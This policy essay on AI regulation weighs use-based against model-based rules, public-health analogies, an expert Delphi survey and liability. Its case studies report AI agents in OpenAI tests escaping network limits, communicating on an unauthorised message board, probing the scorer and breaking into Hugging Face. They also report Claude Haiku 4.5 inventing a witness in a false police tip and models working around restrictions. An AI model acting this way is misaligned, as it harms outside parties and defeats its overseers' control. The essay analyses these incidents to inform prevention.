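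A company usually can't avoid such rules by moving its headquarters, because the EU's laws apply to anyone who sells there. But it can keep a product out of the EU. Meta said in 2024 that it would do this with a new model that could process images as well as text, and blamed unpredictable regulation.

Users can also get around a local rule. When Italy's privacy regulator forced ChatGPT offline there in 2023, David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italian programmers' output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. Meanwhile, more Italians used tools that hide a person's location. Banning a popular product in one country may do little if it remains available in others. A state can enforce its rules on driverless cars much more easily because the cars drive on its roads.

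### Should rules bind models or uses?

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, thinks laws should regulate what people do with AI, not the development of models. In a passage quoted by Willison (2024), he argues that the maker of a model can't prevent every harmful use, just as the maker of a web browser or a calculator can't. He warns that if the law made such companies liable for misuse, only big businesses with large legal teams could afford to build general-purpose tools. He would regulate high-risk uses, such as those in healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure.

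*Mapping AI Policy*, a guide for lawmakers, supports part of his argument. It compares a model to an electric motor, whose safety depends on what people build with it. A hospital's regulator knows which mistakes would hurt patients, while someone testing only the model has to guess. A rule on how models are used also avoids burdening the many people who use the same model for something harmless.

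But regulating a list of uses would miss some harms. AI agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing experimental models, before any customer could use them. According to Xinhua, about 700 agents took part over two and a half days and gained access to five customer datasets. Criminals who steal a model, or download a publicly available one, won't seek a regulator's approval before using it. And a school that buys a tutoring chatbot can't retrain the underlying model, so a rule that binds only the school won't fix a fault in the model.

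Howard's argument is strongest for harms that depend on the setting, such as a biased hiring tool or a bad medical recommendation. It is much weaker for dangers that come from the model itself and can spread before anyone puts the model to a regulated use. The EU regulates both models and uses, which makes its law longer and more complicated.

Choosing to regulate uses doesn't guarantee success either. New York City's hiring law and California's driverless car permits both regulate uses, but only the permits gave officials much control. Some rules on models also wouldn't have prevented the Hugging Face attack. A licence required only for release would have come too late, because the models were still in testing. In a letter to the Senate signed by many other groups, ARI (2026) therefore asked for independent examination of models before companies deploy them, even internally. A regulator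 would need access to the company while the work is going on, as the evaluators in the SAFE AI draft would have.

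## Which approach fits which kind of AI harm?

A single measure is unlikely to prevent harms as different as a wrong answer about medicine, a biased hiring tool and a group of escaped AI agents. Public health evidence is a good guide to only some AI harms.

### Where the public health comparison holds

The comparison with public health works best for harms that resemble eating too much salt, where each person's risk is small but many people face it. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey which found that one in six American adults gets health information from chatbots at least once a month. That is roughly 45 million people. If chatbots seriously misled one in 10,000 of them each month, about 4,500 people would be affected. Most of them would have had no reason to worry, so advice aimed at vulnerable users would miss them. A company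 that made its chatbot's answers safer would reach them all, much as millers do when they add folic acid to flour.

Partial success also helps with harms of this kind. If bakers who supply 95% of a country's bread cut the salt in it, the public gets about 95% of the benefit, because the remaining bakers affect only their own customers.

### When one careless company is enough

Relying on each company to act responsibly is much riskier when a single failure could harm everyone. Suppose ten companies have models that could help somebody make a biological weapon, and each has a 95% chance of taking adequate care. If those chances are independent, the chance that all ten take adequate care is only 60% (0.95¹⁰). If the same odds applied independently each year, the chance of five years without a lapse would be 8%.

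The average level of care can be misleading here:

| How likely each company is to take adequate care | Average | Chance that all ten do |
|---|---|---|
| All ten: 95% | 95% | 60% |
| Nine: 100%; one: 50% | 95% | 50% |
| Nine: 95%; one: 50% | 90.5% | 32% |
| All ten: 99% | 99% | 90% |
| All ten: 99.5% | 99.5% | 95% |

Most lapses would probably cause no harm. The companies' chances of taking care are also unlikely to be independent. That was a problem for the ten engineers checking one model, because only one of them had to catch a hazard and they tended to miss the same ones. It helps when all ten companies have to take care, because they are more likely to do so together. If they always succeed or fail together, the chance that all ten take care is 95%, but the other 5% of the time all ten are careless at once.

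Voluntary commitments are weak protection against this kind of risk because everyone's safety depends largely on the company least likely to keep its promise. A binding rule helps only if it makes that company more careful.

Public health officials have faced such risks too, and handled them differently from salt. In 1978 a medical photographer who worked above a smallpox laboratory in Birmingham, England, died of the disease. Other laboratories then destroyed their stocks of the virus or handed them over, and by the mid-1980s only two in the world officially kept any. Governments could similarly limit how many companies build the most dangerous models, but that would give those companies even more power.

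Diet also changes slowly enough for researchers to keep up. Salt had the same effect on the body in 2007 as in 1979, so a study of Finland over those 28 years is still useful. Parikh and colleagues point out that the most rigorous studies of AI used models that newer ones have since surpassed. Findings about people probably stay valid longer than findings about models. A doctor's tendency to accept an AI's suggestions won't disappear with the next model, but the share of suggestions that are wrong may change a lot.

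### Whom do experts hold responsible?

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries who should deal with AI risks and who is most exposed to them. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing others' ratings and reasons. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed them all. The questions covered 24 kinds of risk, but experts rated only the ones they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each.

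On a scale from 1 to 5, the median responsibility rating was 4 or 5 for nearly every risk for companies that make general-purpose models and for governments, regulators and standards bodies. Members of the public affected by AI mostly got 2 or 3. In the main results, users got moderate ratings at most, but Saeri and colleagues later describe users' responsibility as moderate to high for many risks.

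The vulnerability ratings were almost the reverse. Users and the public got 4 or 5 for nearly every risk, while AI companies typically got 3 or 4. One expert wrote that holding affected people responsible "risks reinforcing harm by misplacing accountability".

Saeri and colleagues compare this mismatch to aviation, where passengers suffer from a crash but engineers, manufacturers and regulators have to prevent it. Standards, enforcement and liability give those in charge a reason to protect everyone else. They argue that such arrangements are new or missing for AI.

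The experts also estimated the chance that each of the 24 risks would cause a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They put the chance at 10% or more for 18 risks if companies and governments carried on as usual, but above 10% for only five if these organisations made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". The estimate for competition between AI companies and between states fell from about 17% to 7%, so the experts seem to think that governments and companies can restrain this competition. However, the survey didn't specify the efforts, so different experts may have imagined quite different policies.

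All of this is opinion, from people who may worry about AI more than most. Specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with a good record do. The group was also mostly Western, with 79% from Europe or North America. The definition of responsibility combined the ability to act, the duty to act and a share in causing the harm, so a government could get a 5 because it ought to act, even if it lacked the expertise to do so.

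The bigger limitation is that Saeri and colleagues didn't ask which measures work. People can agree that drug companies are responsible for the safety of their drugs and still disagree about whether lawsuits or licences make drugs safer. The ratings support putting most of the responsibility on AI companies and governments, but they are little help in choosing between liability and rules set in advance.

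### Matching the measure to the harm

Which approach fits a given AI harm depends on at least five conditions. Some come from Shavell's comparison of liability and regulation, and others from the evidence on engineers, users and companies. No study has tested them together, so the table is only a rough guide.

| | Favours individual judgement | Favours a default | Favours liability | Favours an advance rule |
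|---|---|---|---|---|
| How severe is one failure? | Minor | Minor, but repeated across many people | Serious, but the company can pay | More than any company could pay for |
| Can anyone reverse the harm? | Yes, if someone notices in time | Usually | No, but money can compensate | No, and money is little help |
| Who controls the cause? | The person doing the task | The company that designs the product | A company that a court can identify | Several competitors, any of which could cause the harm |
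| Can victims trace the harm? | The person doing the task sees the mistake | They don't need to | Yes | Often not, but inspectors can check the precaution |
| How novel is the task? | New or unusual | Routine | New to regulators, familiar to the company | Familiar enough to write a test for |

The conditions sometimes conflict. The most dangerous AI risks could be severe and irreversible, which favours advance rules, but they are also new, which makes detailed rules hard to write. Thalidomide posed a similar problem. The FDA could block it without a detailed test for birth defects because the manufacturer had to show that the drug was safe. For risks that are both severe and new, a licence is therefore likely to work better than a detailed standard, though it will also delay some safe models.

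Two features of biased hiring favour liability: one rejection is rarely a catastrophe, and the employer could afford to pay for it. But liability depends on people suing, and applicants seldom do because they can't trace the harm.

### A doctor who accepts a wrong recommendation

In a 2024 survey that Parikh and colleagues cite, two-thirds of American doctors reported using AI in their work. A doctor's individual judgement cannot catch every wrong recommendation about a patient, even though the doctor is trained, can examine the patient and can often change the treatment later. Automation bias affects even very experienced doctors, and some mistakes are impossible to see in a single patient.

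In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined an algorithm that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost and treated the patients with the highest predicted costs as the sickest. Because less money had been spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, the algorithm underestimated how sick Black patients were. Correcting the error would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected for extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%.

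Doctors had some say in who joined the programme, but their decisions made up for only a small part of the bias. Each doctor saw individual patients whose scores looked plausible, while the pattern was visible only across thousands of records. The algorithm should have been tested before hospitals relied on it, to see whether its scores meant the same thing for different groups of patients. Hospitals can also guard against more ordinary mistakes by having doctors record their own view before they see an algorithm's output.

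People still disagree about who should pay when AI harms a patient. Making doctors pay gives them a reason to check the algorithm's output, but the company that supplies the algorithm can fix it for every patient at once. It is also unclear how sceptical doctors should be of AI. Parikh and colleagues cite evidence that AI has helped emergency departments decide which patients to treat first, so doctors who routinely overruled it could harm patients too.

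### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model's task was to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the message, in which the model claimed to recall someone "matching the description", although the page didn't contain a description.

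Anthropic's staff had tried to prevent harm with instructions that barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, buying anything, giving personal details or sending anything destructive, but didn't rule out submitting forms. The police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. The police then found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached investigators.

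A safer default would have blocked every action except those the test required. Forgetting to list a permitted action usually just blocks something harmless, while forgetting to list a forbidden one leaves it allowed. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since adopted a blunter version of this idea by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations. This protects outsiders even if nobody remembers to mention forms, but it also makes the tests less realistic.

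Liability would have done little, because one tip in a spam folder doesn't cause a loss worth suing over. A duty to notify affected organisations within a few days would have dealt with the delay, which the police called "unacceptable".

Anthropic and the police also disagree about how much the incident mattered. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says that this and similar cases had "minimal real-world impact". The police replied that unsolved cases involve real victims and grieving families. Both positions are reasonable, since this tip did almost no damage but Anthropic hadn't arranged for anyone to catch it.

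The cause isn't entirely clear either. Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour in its report to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping, and says it is changing its training to make this rarer. That explanation fits the tip poorly, because the instructions didn't restrict sending forms, so there was nothing to work around. The missing restriction explains why the model could send the form, but not why it invented a witness.

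### The break-in at Hugging Face

In the July 2026 break-in, several people at OpenAI saw signs of trouble before the agents attacked another company. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that in late May an internal team noticed an agent using an unauthorised message board and agents reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using a message board to move through the network. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), on-call staff decided the test didn't need to stop.

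In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. The security team fixed the immediate problems and the tests resumed, but OpenAI says the leaders of that response didn't realise how significant the message board was. The agents found new ways to communicate and reach the internet, and within days they had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July, after another alert.

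In the tutoring chatbot example, nobody recognised the hazard. Here people noticed parts of it, but that didn't lead anyone to stop the tests in time. OpenAI could have had a rule that any unauthorised internet access stops a test until someone outside the team approves a restart. On-call staff then wouldn't have had to judge how serious each alert was.

It might also have helped if OpenAI had run the tests with its product safeguards on by default. It used fewer, and its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that the product safeguards would have detected the incident as unsafe. But the June alert shows that detecting a problem isn't enough if nobody has to act on it.

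The test itself contributed to the attack. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. Agents kept trying riskier methods instead of giving up. The unsolved tasks were what James Reason, writing about hospitals, calls a latent condition. Removing them or letting agents report that a task looked impossible might have prevented much of the trouble.

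OpenAI has since tightened its isolation of test systems and its monitoring, but it can relax both at any time. The table's conditions favour an advance rule, because a worse incident of this kind could be irreversible and more than one company could cause it. Axios reports that in the following weeks Anthropic and Meta said their models had also hacked real systems during testing. If such incidents count as failures of care, a 95% chance that each of ten companies takes care looks optimistic. Liability could still play a part, since the victim is known and OpenAI can pay. California's suit may settle whether the safeguards were adequate.

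Investigators disagree about what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI says they were searching for solutions to the test. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, concludes in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked and were less interested in stealing answers. The difference matters for prevention because hiding the answers more carefully wouldn't remove the motive to learn about the scorer.

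The independence of that investigation is also disputed. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI chose which dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes it. It also admits that some of its editing decisions reflected a concern about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in.

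METR's remit largely excluded the early warnings and OpenAI's response to them. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* criticizes OpenAI's own report for including none of its employees' reasoning. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the staff who let the test continue in June lacked information, time or the authority to stop it, and each problem would call for a different remedy.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents and investigate the worst in depth, ideally with independent researchers. A commenter on the forum version of METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, suggests that the law should require investigations above a certain level of severity. Air crash investigators already have such powers.

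### An epidemiology of AI

Case studies can show how a harm happened but not how common it is. To find that out, Parikh and colleagues propose measuring people's exposure to AI and tracking their health over time, as epidemiologists do with air pollution.

Parikh and colleagues distinguish personal exposure to AI, such as asking a chatbot for advice, from ambient exposure, which people get whether they choose it or not. For example, someone who has never used a chatbot may wait longer in an emergency department because an algorithm ranked other patients higher. Parikh and colleagues suggest regulation for ambient exposure, and education and behaviour change for personal exposure. The second suggestion is too narrow, because companies can also make chatbots safer for the people who choose to use them.

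In one example, researchers would follow 13- to 17-year-olds with no history of depression for a year, record their chatbot use through surveys and app logs, and count how many become depressed. They would have to allow for the possibility that teenagers already prone to depression use chatbots more. The chatbot may also change during the year, and because it adapts to each user, two teenagers who use it equally often may have very different experiences.

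Such studies would need to be large. If heavy use raised the share of teenagers who become depressed in a year from 5% to 6%, researchers would need about 8,000 heavy users and 8,000 others for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For a cause of death that kills 10 in 100,000 people a year, researchers would need over 4 million people in each group to detect a rise to 12. The American survey that Parikh and colleagues use to illustrate their ideas had 1,163 respondents, and they say no nationally representative survey yet links AI use to health.

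Changes in policy could provide quicker evidence. OpenAI's teen version of ChatGPT applies to 17-year-olds but not to 18-year-olds, so researchers could compare how the health of the two groups changed after August 2026. Comparing changes would reduce the effect of existing differences between the groups, such as more 18-year-olds having left school. But OpenAI holds the records of who used which version. Parikh and colleagues therefore want governments to require AI companies to share data with independent researchers, with safeguards for privacy.

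Even with that data, this method suits harms that are already happening to many people. Regulators can't use past cases to estimate how likely an unprecedented catastrophe is, so they would have to rely on tests, near misses and expert judgement.
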